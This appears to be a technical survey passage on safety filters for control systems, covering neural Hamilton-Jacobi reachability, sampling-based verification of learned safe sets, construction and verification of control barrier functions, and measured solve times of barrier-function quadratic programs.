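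A warm start keeps the grid but begins from an earlier solution. Suppose the braking car's net deceleration drops from 5 to 4 m/s², so that it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40. After working back two seconds, a solver that starts from scratch has reached 32 metres, while one that starts from the old table has reached 46.4. Both need five seconds of simulated time to reach 50, so in this example the warm start gives a better early answer but does not reach the final one sooner. If the solver never raises a value, as Weekly and Bayen's does not, a warm start also cannot account for improvements to the system. If the brakes improved, such a solver would keep the old 40 metres, which is safe but too cautious. Warm starts also do not raise the limit on the number of variables, because the grid is as large as before.

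### Training a network on the equation

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2020, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. In high dimensions, no correct values are available for training, so training uses the variational inequality instead. At each sampled state, the program inserts the network's output and slopes into the left-hand side of the inequality. The result, called the residual, would be zero for the true value function, so training pushes its size towards zero.

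Suppose the network for the braking car has learned V = d − 0.08v², which implies a stopping distance of 32 metres at 20 m/s. The slope in speed is then −3.2, so H and the residual are both −20 + 3.2 × 5 = −4. The program can detect the mistake without being given the correct distance, 40 metres. A network that implied 50 metres would have a residual of +5. The training objective penalises the two mistakes almost equally, although only the first is dangerous.

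The network first learns the margin function, which is the correct answer at the end of the horizon, and then trains on gradually earlier times. Bansal and Tomlin drew 65,000 random states per training step. They used sine functions inside the network because the common alternatives represent slopes poorly. Without sine functions, errors in the three-variable benchmark were roughly ten times larger.

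On that benchmark, the network's mean squared error against a grid solution was 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01, compared with a collision distance of 0.25. The network misclassified 0.43% of the volume and took 16 hours to train. When Bansal and Tomlin described the same chase with six variables instead of three, the error stayed about the same and training took 17 hours. This is encouraging, but the six-variable problem may have been easy to learn because its solution can still be expressed in three variables.

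Problems with nine and ten variables took 20 and 25 hours, and had no reference solution for comparison. In the nine-variable problem, a pursuer chases two vehicles. DeepReach found states from which the pursuer can force those two vehicles to collide with each other, which an analysis of one pair at a time misses. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general, but they suspect that many robotic systems have simpler value functions than one would expect from their number of variables.

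### Results since 2025

A small residual does not guarantee a correct answer. The equation links each value only to its neighbours, so errors can spread from later times to earlier ones even when the network satisfies the equation almost everywhere. Feng, Qiu and Bansal demonstrated this with a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling three metres apart. The problem has two state variables and one fixed parameter, so it can be solved on a grid. DeepReach's solution had a mean squared error of 7.81, a typical error of 2.8 metres, and classified far too many states as safe.

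To fix this, they also give the network approximate values of V. From a random starting state, a program simulates 100 variants of a control sequence, keeps the best, and repeats this ten times. The smallest margin along the best path is an estimate of V, usually too low because a better sequence may exist. For the drone, processing 300 starting states took about a second and reduced the error to 0.009, or typically about 0.1 metres. The table shows the share of all states that they could verify as safe, using a sampling test with a 99.9% standard.

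| System | Variables | DeepReach | With simulated values | Training time with simulated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 and a parameter | 0% | 24.6% (true share 26.2%) | 0.1 hours |
| Race car on a track | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5 hours |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3 hours |
| Publisher-subscriber network | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

The race car took longer than the quadrotor although it has fewer variables, so a problem's structure can matter more than its dimension. The 40-variable network is an easier problem than its size suggests, because one variable drives all the others and the problem splits into small parts. The horizons were only 1 or 1.2 seconds, so these sets have the same weakness as shields with limited lookahead.

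Once trained, the race car's network produced a safe action in about 2 milliseconds. In 30 simulated runs, a driver trained by imitation always crashed, after 36 metres on average. With a filter based on the network, it had no collisions in 25 seconds of driving.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that doesn't use the gradient of the value function. In most vehicle models, the best emergency action pushes each input to one of its limits, so the method tries both limits and compares the values of the resulting states. It also divides the time horizon into windows and trains on them from last to first, finishing each before starting the next.

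One of their tests was a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate. The network classified 3.73% of states as safe, and the researchers could verify 3.65% at a 99% standard. These shares are low because gravity pushes the quadrotor past a speed limit from most random starting states. The 2025 method, which had done so well near the pillar, yielded no verifiable safe set here, so a good result on one 13-variable problem is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

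Their method also handled the ten-variable problem from the original DeepReach study, in which two oncoming cars pass a stranded vehicle. It failed in 286 of 100,000 simulations that began from realistic starting positions. On an 80-variable version of the publisher-subscriber network, which has a known solution, it accepted 2.1% of the states it should have rejected.

Other work removes narrower obstacles. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) concentrates training on the boundary of the safe set, because sampling states uniformly is inefficient in complex high-dimensional systems. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) handles systems whose Hamiltonian has no explicit formula by solving numerically for the best control and the worst disturbance during training.

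### Checking a learned safe set by sampling

A trained network always has errors, so its safe set is only a candidate. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test it by simulation. They keep only states whose learned value exceeds some level δ, draw N of them at random, and simulate the learned safety controller from each. If k simulations fail, they look for a failure rate ε that satisfies

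$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate were ε. If this probability is very small, the true rate is almost certainly lower than ε. The researchers can then state, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe.

With no failures, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For β = 10⁻¹⁶, showing that at least 99.9% of the set is safe takes about 37,000 simulations. A standard of 99.99% takes about 368,000, and 99.9999% about 37 million. Raising the confidence level adds relatively few simulations because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, but each additional nine in the safety standard requires about ten times as many.

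The formula does not include the number of variables, so the test needs no more samples for 40 variables than for two. Lin and Bansal applied it to three cars with nine variables in total, and in one case found 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations. For β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives a safe share of at least 99.97%. The earlier method in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) accepted only sets in which no sample failed. Allowing some failures enlarged the accepted set for the three cars from 56% to 81% of all states but lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%.

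Lin and Bansal also derived the guarantee from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to bound a model's errors. The two approaches give the same bound.

### Unsafe states that sampling can miss

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) criticizes learned safe sets for being approximate and lacking a formal guarantee. A sampling test only partly addresses this, because it bounds the share of unsafe states but doesn't locate them. If 0.1% of the states in an accepted set were unsafe, and all of those unsafe states lay in the 1% of the set where a vehicle spends its time, one in ten of the states the vehicle visits would be unsafe.

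Such concentration is plausible for a filter, which takes over only when the system reaches the edge of the safe set. Random samples rarely land near a given part of that edge. For the 40-variable network, *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared learned boundaries with the known solution on 100 two-dimensional slices. The 2025 method of Feng, Qiu and Bansal had the best score by volume, with 0.25% of its predicted safe states failing. But its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72 slices, including nine where it had no boundary. The new method in *Contract2Reach* had the wrong number of curves on 27 slices, but 3% of its predicted safe states failed. A volume score alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two methods.

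Lin and Bansal's theorem holds for any distribution of starting states, so a designer can sample them from the edge of the safe set or from recorded operation. The guarantee applies to that distribution and no longer holds if the agent later learns to behave differently.

Lin and Bansal left disturbances to future work, since a simulation is informative only if its disturbance is close to the worst possible. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee that covers any disturbance within the allowed bounds and holds for all candidate levels δ at once. If the guarantee held for only one level at a time, a designer who tried many levels on the same samples might pick one that passed by luck. The paper also demonstrates, in a robot simulation, a system that updates the certified set in real time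 as obstacles change.

A stricter approach proves an error bound for every state. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) uses a solver to search the whole continuous domain for a point where the residual exceeds a limit. If the solver finds one, the network is trained further around it. If no such point exists, the learned value is within a known distance ε of the true value everywhere, and subtracting ε from the learned value gives a set that is certainly safe.

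Solanki and colleagues' main example has only a position and a speed, like the braking car, and a network with 16 neurons. Proving ε = 0.30 took 1,367 seconds. The best bound they could prove was 0.243, which is coarse for a problem whose margin function is never below −0.5. The verification runs took nearly three hours in total. DeepReach's networks are much larger, with three layers of 512 neurons each, and Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that their solver limits network size in practice.

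*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) combines a search for counterexamples with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that can prove properties of some neural networks. It also uses networks trained on sampled data to approximate the system's motion and safety margin, so the proof holds only for those approximations.

Proofs of this kind subtract the worst error found anywhere from the value everywhere, so one bad region can make the whole safe set too small. *ConDR* (2026) instead trains the network towards functions whose residual has the sign that makes errors cautious. If the sign is right at every state, the learned unsafe set contains the true one, and the size of the error affects only how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily. Training cannot ensure this sign everywhere, so the result still needs a separate check.

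## Constructing and verifying barrier functions for high-dimensional systems

A control barrier function can be a single line of algebra, whereas a value function needs a large table or network. This compact form does not necessarily avoid the state-space explosion, because validating a barrier function requires proving that its defining condition holds at every state in the safe set. For systems with many variables, this proof is often the hard part of the computation, and it must be done before deployment.

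### The barrier condition

Suppose a system moves according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where x is the state, f describes how the system moves without any input, and g describes how the input u changes that motion. The controller can choose u from a set U, such as all accelerations the motor can produce. A function h is a control barrier function if it is negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

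$$\max_{u \in U}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\gamma\, h(x)$$

in every state where h(x) ≥ 0, for some constant γ > 0. The left-hand side is the fastest rise in h that the controller can achieve. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero.

If the system starts in the set where h ≥ 0 and the controller always picks an input that meets this condition, the system never leaves that set. The derivative of h·e^(γt) is (ḣ + γh)·e^(γt), which is never negative under the condition. So h·e^(γt) never decreases, which means h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt) ≥ 0.

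For the braking car from the previous section, which can always decelerate at 5 m/s², the value function h = d − v²/10 is such a barrier. When the car decelerates at u, h changes at a rate of −v + uv/5. Full braking makes this rate zero, so the condition holds everywhere in the safe set. At 20 m/s and a distance of 50 metres, h is 10 metres. With γ = 1, h may fall by at most 10 metres per second, which requires a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s², so the filter brakes gently well before full braking becomes necessary.

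For a given state, the barrier condition is one linear inequality in u, however complicated f and g are. More state variables make h and its gradient slower to evaluate, but they don't add inequalities.

### What makes a candidate invalid

Limits on the input are the most common problem. A designer who overestimates how hard the car can brake might choose h = d − v²/20. At 20 m/s and 20 metres, h is zero, so the car counts as just safe, but keeping h from falling would take a deceleration of 10 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. No permitted input satisfies the inequality, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The flaw shows only near the edge of the supposed safe set, so ordinary test drives could easily miss it.

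The simplest candidate, h = d, fails for a different reason. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, because braking affects the distance only through the speed. The input first appears in the second derivative of h, so h has relative degree two. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe the usual remedy, a chain of conditions. For the car, the designer defines a second function

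$$\varphi = \dot h + \gamma_1 h = \gamma_1 d - v$$

and requires φ̇ ≥ −γ₂φ, which does contain u. If h and φ both start non-negative, both stay so.

The chain doesn't remove the input limits. At the edge of the new safe set, where v = γ₁d, the car has to decelerate at γ₁v. With γ₁ = 1, the filter would allow 20 m/s at 20 metres and then require braking at 20 m/s². If the top speed is 20 m/s, the brakes are strong enough only for γ₁ ≤ 0.25. With γ₁ = 0.25, this general recipe gives a valid barrier, but the filter keeps the car 80 metres away at top speed, although 40 would be enough.

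A valid barrier can also cause problems in variables it does not constrain. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep h non-negative while other parts of the state grow without bound, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. For example, someone balancing a broom on one hand has to move the hand under the broom as it tips. If a filter stops the hand at the edge of a table, the broom can fall even though the hand never crosses the edge.

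### Why checking every state is hard

Checking the condition at one state takes a few multiplications. Checking it at every state can be as hard as a combinatorial puzzle. Take whole numbers a₁ to aₙ and the polynomial

$$p(x) = (a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n)^2 + (x_1^2-1)^2 + \dots + (x_n^2-1)^2$$

The polynomial p(x) is zero only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1 and the signed numbers add up to zero, which means that the numbers split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If another variable y changes at the rate p(x) and the candidate barrier is h = y, then checking whether h strictly increases everywhere on the boundary would also determine whether such a split exists.

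Barriers represented by neural networks have the same difficulty. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, a method that is fast on every system will therefore fail to recognise some valid barriers.

### Sums of squares and linear programs

Sum-of-squares programming replaces the hard question with an easier one. Instead of asking whether a polynomial is ever negative, it asks whether the polynomial is a sum of squares, in which case it clearly isn't. For example, x² − 4x + 5 equals (x − 2)² + 1. In general, a polynomial p of degree 2k is a sum of squares exactly when

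$$p(x) = z(x)^{\top} Q\, z(x)$$

for some matrix Q without negative eigenvalues, where z lists all products of the variables up to degree k. Searching for such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that solvers can handle efficiently as long as the matrix is small. With n variables, its side is C(n+k, k), the number of entries in z.

A standard solver also has to match every coefficient of p, and in each iteration it solves a linear system with one row per coefficient. The last column gives the memory needed to store that system in full at 8 bytes per entry.

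| Variables | Degree of p | Side of Q | Coefficients | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 28 | 210 | 0.35 megabytes |
| 12 | 6 | 455 | 18,564 | 2.8 gigabytes |
| 30 | 6 | 5,456 | 1.9 million | 30 terabytes |

For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial. A workstation can handle twelve variables, which is far too many for a grid, but it cannot handle thirty unless the designer can exploit symmetry or sparsity.

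The polynomial degree is the weak point, because nobody knows in advance how high it has to be. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system with only two variables for which earlier work found no polynomial barrier of degree below six. In *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026), raising the degree setting from 2 to 4 increased the number of parameters from 870 to 16,360. The smaller problem took 11 seconds, and the paper gives no time for the larger one.

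Running times also rise steeply with the number of variables. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) ran the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT on linear systems with four, six and eight variables. It took 0.8, 7.7 and 67.8 seconds, about nine times as long for every two variables added. These systems had no control input, which makes the problem easier. With an input, the program has to find the barrier and a controller together. The barrier condition then contains products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. Programs usually fix one part while improving the other, which is not guaranteed to find the best answer.

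The method also requires polynomial equations of motion. Because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, a failed search doesn't show that no barrier exists.

Linear programming can also produce barrier functions. Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, start from a fixed controller that respects the input limits. They approximate the controlled motion with a function that is linear in each cell of a partition, and look for a barrier that is linear in the same cells. The barrier condition is then linear in each cell, so it holds throughout a cell if it holds at the corners, which leaves finitely many linear inequalities to solve. They then check the result against the true equations of motion. Where the check fails, they allow for a larger approximation error in that cell and solve again.

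Samanipour and Poonawala solve the problem for several values of γ and take the union of the resulting safe sets. The union is also safe because a system that starts in one of the sets stays in it. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart-pole, which have two and four variables. A box-shaped cell has 16 corners in four dimensions and 4,096 in twelve, and the number of cells tends to grow too. The method therefore doesn't avoid exponential growth in general.

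### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

A value function gives the largest possible safe set, but the filter has to store the function. A backup barrier avoids storing a large set. The designer chooses a backup controller, such as full braking, and a small set of states known to be safe, such as those in which the car stands still before the wall. A state counts as safe if the backup controller would bring the system from there into the small set without an accident. The filter checks this by simulating the manoeuvre in every control cycle.

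The filter must also know how its present input would change the simulated path. It therefore computes, along with the path, a matrix Φ that records how each later state depends on the current one:

$$\dot\Phi = J\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi(0) = I$$

Here J contains the slopes of the controlled motion along the path. With n variables, the filter tracks n + n² numbers, which is 156 for twelve variables and 930 for thirty. Each simulation step multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. A four-second manoeuvre in steps of 0.02 seconds therefore takes about 350,000 operations for twelve variables and 5.4 million for thirty. At a billion operations per second, these take 0.35 and 5.4 milliseconds, not counting the time to evaluate the equations of motion. The computation no longer grows exponentially with n, but for the larger system the simulation alone would use more than half of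 a 10-millisecond control period.

Each simulated moment also adds an inequality to the filter's optimisation problem, which makes 200 added inequalities in this example. The designer needs a margin to account for what happens between those moments.

The safe set can also shrink, because it contains only states that the chosen manoeuvre can rescue. It doesn't shrink for the car facing a wall, because full braking is the best response. If the obstacle were a narrow post, a car that could swerve would be safe much closer to it, but a filter with braking as its only backup would still stop the car at the braking distance. The designer still has to supply a known safe set, as Samanipour and Poonawala note of a smoothed version of these barriers. This is easy for a car, which can stop, but an aeroplane's designer might use a circling pattern and would have to show that the aircraft can hold it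 indefinitely.

### Barriers on simplified models

A four-legged robot with three joints per leg has 36 state variables, made up of 12 joint angles, six body coordinates, and their velocities. To keep such a robot away from obstacles, engineers often treat it as a point on the floor that moves at the commanded velocity, and leave the legs to a separate walking controller. The barrier then depends on two variables instead of 36.

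The robot doesn't follow commands exactly, so the barrier needs a margin. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and suppose the real velocity differs from the commanded one by at most ε. If the command satisfies the barrier condition, the real motion satisfies

$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma h - \varepsilon$$

and h can't fall below −ε/γ. With an error of 0.1 m/s and γ = 0.5 per second, 20 centimetres of extra clearance are enough.

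The weak point is ε, which engineers usually measure in trials because deriving it from the full model would bring back all 36 variables. The measured value may not hold on ice or loose gravel. The barrier also doesn't prevent the robot from falling over. Much of the reduction in computation comes from replacing the hardest part of the proof with an assumption about the walking controller.

Simplified models of aircraft usually describe small deviations from steady flight. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a linear model with eight variables, four of them for the aileron and rudder, to design a filter for an aircraft at 25,000 feet and Mach 0.7. The filter limits roll rate, sideslip and sideways acceleration. It kept all three within their limits in a 30-second nonlinear simulation of the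 whole aircraft, with sideways acceleration peaking at 0.0077 g against a limit of 0.008 g. The proofs cover only the linear model, and a single manoeuvre at one flight condition is modest evidence for the rest of the flight envelope.

### Training and checking neural barriers

A neural network can represent barriers that no short formula can express. Vertovec and colleagues train such a network in two phases. It first learns to give positive values to safe sample states and negative values to unsafe ones. The training objective then adds a penalty at every sampled state where the barrier condition fails even with the best input within the limits. The result is only a candidate, because the condition may fail between the samples.

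Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. If it is known which units are active, meaning that z is positive, the whole network reduces to a linear function w·x + b. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear in each. An exact check lists the regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through. In each of them, it has to show that every boundary point has a permitted input with

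$$w\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge 0$$

When each input has its own upper and lower limit, its best value is always one of the two, so the program can substitute that value directly, leaving x as the only unknown.

The corners between regions need separate treatment. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give the example h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| for a system with

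$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2$$

The safe set is a diamond. On each of its four sides, a large enough u pushes the system back inside, so the barrier would pass a check of the sides alone. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever u is, and the system leaves the diamond. To stay inside near that corner, the controller would have to push x₁ hard to the left on one side and hard to the right on the other.

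This difficulty disappears if there is no input to choose. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is then enough to check each region, without checking all the combinations of regions that meet at corners. Its method can also prove that a candidate barrier function is invalid.

The number of regions largely determines the running time. In *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a network with two layers of eight units, trained for a spacecraft with six variables, had 2,753 boundary regions when the training penalty on their number was weak. A network with 16 units per layer had 204,175. A stronger penalty reduced these counts to 418 and 13,930. For the smaller network, the stronger penalty did not reduce the share of the safe region that the barrier covered.

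The table gives some of the hardest cases from these studies. The times for the 2023 method come from the *SEEV* paper.

| Method | Variables | Input to choose | Hidden layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 6 | yes | 4 of 8 units | 5 minutes |
| *SEEV*, 2024 | 6 | yes | 4 of 8 units | 1 minute |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 8 | no | 4 of 16 units | over 3 hours |
| *SEEV*, 2024 | 8 | no | 4 of 16 units | 22 seconds |
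| Ren and colleagues | 3 | no | 2 of 96 units | 5.5 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | no | 2 of 8 units | 6 minutes |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | no | 2 of 12 units | 8.6 hours |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | yes | 2 of 64 units | 36 minutes |

The systems and computers differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods, except where the *SEEV* paper compares two methods on the same system. The growth in verification time within a single study is more informative. In the six-variable system of Ren and colleagues, verification took about 90 times as long when both layers were made 50% wider. The 8.6-hour run proved that the candidate was invalid, so the designer would have had to train another network and check it again.

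Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slopes and the equations of motion in each. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the barrier conditions hold in a simplex, the program cuts it in two and recomputes them. Because the method doesn't list the network's linear regions, it also works for smooth networks, which have none. On the same networks, it took 2 and 6 seconds for two systems that took the general-purpose solver dReal 635 and 1,820 seconds, and dReal ran out of time on two others.

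The number of pieces still rises quickly with the number of variables. A system with two variables and limited inputs needed 4,608 pieces and 6 seconds, while the cart-pole, with four variables, needed about 3 million pieces and 36 minutes. If adding two more variables multiplied the time by the same factor, a six-variable system would take nine days. Two systems are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the researchers used a graphics card from 2016, so current hardware would be much faster. But at this rate, a computer ten times as fast would not offset even one extra variable.

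The cart-pole safety rule limits only the cart's position, so a filter that enforces it may let the pole fall. The check covers pole angles only up to 30 degrees, so the proof no longer applies if the pole falls further.

### Several barriers at once

Most systems have more than one safety rule, and barriers that were verified separately can conflict, leaving the filter with no permitted input. For example, a pilot might need to climb to avoid a mountain and, at the same time, descend to avoid a storm.

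Mousavi and colleagues give an exact test for linear systems with linear safety limits. Each barrier condition then sets a lower or upper bound on a fixed combination of the inputs. Conditions on the same combination reduce to one interval, from the largest lower bound to the smallest upper bound. If the different combinations and the actuator limits can vary independently, the filter has a solution exactly when every interval contains a value the actuators can produce. In the aircraft example, six conditions reduced to two intervals, and the filter needed no optimisation solver.

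One of their examples is an object with position x₁ and velocity x₂, whose acceleration u must stay between −2 and 2. Five barriers limit its motion, one of them h = x₁ + x₂ + 1. With γ = 1, this barrier requires

$$u \ \ge\ -1 - x_1 - 2x_2$$

At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the object is safe under all the barriers, but this one requires an acceleration of at least 2.6. A larger γ would lower that requirement. At position 1.8 and the same velocity, however, h is zero, so γ has no effect and the acceleration must be at least 2.8.

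The safe set was therefore too large. Mousavi and colleagues reduced it by tightening the conditions on position, and calculated that a common γ of at least 7/19, about 0.37, gives the filter a solution everywhere in the smaller set. Their general test is a linear program that uses the inequalities describing the set, so it doesn't have to list the set's corners. The program's size grows only polynomially with the number of variables and barriers, so it can realistically handle systems with dozens of variables. Nonlinear systems generally have no equivalent shortcut, because their bounds can vary with the state in complicated ways. For these systems, a program has to search the whole safe set for conflicts, with the same difficulties as for a single barrier.

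### Growth with the number of variables

Once a safety filter has a valid barrier function, running it avoids the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth that limits grids. Whether constructing the barrier also avoids this growth depends on what the designer gives up. Fixing the polynomial degree, fixing the backup manoeuvre or using a linear model makes the growth polynomial, but a barrier may then be impossible to find, cover too few states or hold only for the simplified system.

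Exact verification of neural barriers involves fewer compromises, but the system sizes it can handle are closer to those of grid methods. The largest systems in the table have six variables with a control input and eight without, compared with five or six for a grid. A grid solution also accounts for input limits from the start and gives the largest safe set, whereas a valid neural barrier may still be much too conservative.

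Kranzlmüller and colleagues, who build the proof into training, make the strongest recent case for better scaling. Their program passes whole sets of states through the network, rather than single sample states, and computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs. When the training loss reaches zero, the barrier is proved valid. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems, and the largest, with nine variables, took 1.1 seconds on average.

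They attribute this to polynomial complexity, but their bound covers a single training step and is proportional to the number of sets that enclose the boundary. The bound allows that number to grow exponentially with the number of variables, although the program can discard sets that the boundary doesn't cross.

The test systems also had no control input, and some were easy for their size. For the linear system with four variables, a network without nonlinear units was enough, so a hyperplane separated the starting states from the unsafe ones. One system with two variables took 19 seconds, far longer than the one with nine, because its equations contain an exponential function. The nine-variable result therefore shows that some larger systems have simple barriers that a program can find quickly, but it is weak evidence about a nine-variable drone with limited thrust and several obstacles.

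## Measured solve times of barrier-function filters

Once a system has a valid barrier function, its filter must find the nearest safe input in every control cycle. The solve time depends mainly on the number of barriers and on whether the inputs have limits.

### The quadratic program and its closed form

The barrier condition from the previous section is linear in the input u. Collecting the terms that multiply u gives

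$$a\cdot u \ge b, \qquad a = g(x)^{\top}\nabla h(x), \qquad b = -\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) - \gamma h(x)$$

The filter knows the current state x, so a and b are plain numbers by the time it solves the quadratic program (QP)

$$\min_u \|u-u_p\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot u\ge b,\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}$$

where u_p is the input that the agent proposes.

Without the limits, the inputs that satisfy the condition fill one side of a plane perpendicular to a. If u_p is on that side, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted input lies on the plane, and the shortest way there runs along a, so u = u_p + λa for some number λ. Inserting this into a·u = b gives λ, and one formula covers both cases:

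$$u = u_p + \max\left\{0,\ \frac{b-a\cdot u_p}{\|a\|^2}\right\}a$$

Suppose a robot moves on a floor, its velocity is the input, and it must stay outside a disc of radius 1 around the origin. A suitable barrier is h = |x|² − 1, with γ = 1. At the point (1.5, 0), h is 1.25 and its gradient is (3, 0), so a = (3, 0) and b = −1.25. The agent proposes (−1, 0), straight towards the disc, so a·u_p = −3. The formula gives λ = 1.75/9 ≈ 0.194, and the filter slows the robot to about (−0.417, 0). Any sideways speed in the proposal would pass unchanged, because a has no sideways component.

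### Input limits

When inputs have limits, clipping the formula's result to those limits can violate the barrier condition. Suppose two actuators each range from −1 to 1, the agent proposes (0, 0), and the condition is 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.8. The formula gives (1.12, 0.56). Clipping the first input to 1 lowers 2u₁ + u₂ to 2.56, which violates the condition. The closest action to the proposal that satisfies both the limits and the condition is (1, 0.8), which raises the second input to compensate for the limit on the first.

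*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds such answers in a fixed maximum number of steps. It raises λ from zero and lets each input move until it reaches its limit. The total a·u rises linearly between breakpoints, which are the values of λ where an input starts or stops moving. In the example, the first actuator reaches its limit at λ = 0.5, when the total is 2.5. The second supplies the remaining 0.3 by λ = 0.8. Each input causes at most two breakpoints, so n inputs cause at most 2n, or n if the proposal was within the limits.

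The algorithm also tests whether any solution exists, by setting every input to whichever limit helps most. Here the total is then 3, so no combination of inputs could satisfy a condition that required 3.1.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the algorithm in MATLAB on 2,560 random problems. With 32 inputs, its median time was 0.054 milliseconds, compared with just over 0.5 milliseconds for each of two general-purpose solvers. No problem with 32 inputs needed more than 39 breakpoints, below the bound of 64. But the algorithm handles only one barrier condition at a time, and each input must have separate limits.

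### Several barriers and general-purpose solvers

With several barriers, the nearest safe input usually sits on the edge of some conditions, called the active ones, while the others have room to spare. If the filter knows which conditions are active, it can stack their vectors a as the rows of a matrix A and their bounds in a vector b_A, and the closed form becomes

$$u = u_p + A^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \lambda = (AA^{\top})^{-1}(b_A - A\,u_p)$$

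The difficult part is finding which conditions are active. With m inputs, up to m independent conditions can be active at once, and the number of possible combinations rises steeply with the number of conditions.

An active-set solver guesses which constraints hold with equality (the active set), solves the resulting equations, and then adds or drops constraints until the answer is consistent. If it starts from the previous cycle's active set, it often finishes in one or two steps. It needs more steps when the active set changes, and in the worst case the number of steps can grow exponentially.

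Interior-point solvers approach the solution from inside the permitted region. They usually need a few dozen iterations at most, whatever the state, so their running time varies less, but each iteration must solve a new system of equations. They can also have numerical problems when the permitted region is almost empty. In tests by Autenrieb and colleagues, MATLAB's interior-point solver failed on seven of 1,920 solvable problems, all seven close to having no solution, while the active-set solver solved all 1,920.

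Operator-splitting solvers such as OSQP alternate between solving a linear system and clipping the result to the limits. They can reuse most of the work on the linear system, so each iteration is fast. The number of iterations may range from dozens to thousands, depending on how well the problem is scaled. Capping it makes the running time predictable, but the answer may then slightly violate the constraints.

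### Solving the program in advance

A designer can avoid running a solver during operation by computing the answer for every state beforehand. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* for an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The model's state is two currents, and its inputs are two voltages. The filter has to compute safe voltages from the currents, the proposed voltages and the barrier value.

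Because the model is linear, the same conditions are active throughout each of a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the answer within each region is a fixed linear formula. The motor needed 127 regions. During operation, the program finds the region that applies and evaluates its formula. On a dSPACE 1007, a computer for prototyping control systems, this took 14.5 to 23.7 microseconds on average, depending on how early the filter was set to intervene. The worst case across all 127 regions was 28.04 microseconds, which leaves about 122 microseconds for measuring currents and switching voltages.

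The worst case is more informative than the slowest of a sample of runs, because it covers every region in the table. The method suits small problems, though. If the program tests regions one after another and the time grows in proportion, fewer than 700 regions would fill the whole control period. The number of possible active combinations shows how quickly a table can grow:

| Inputs | Conditions | Possible active combinations |
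|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 56 |
| 2 | 20 | 211 |
| 4 | 20 | 6,196 |
| 9 | 72 | about 99 billion |

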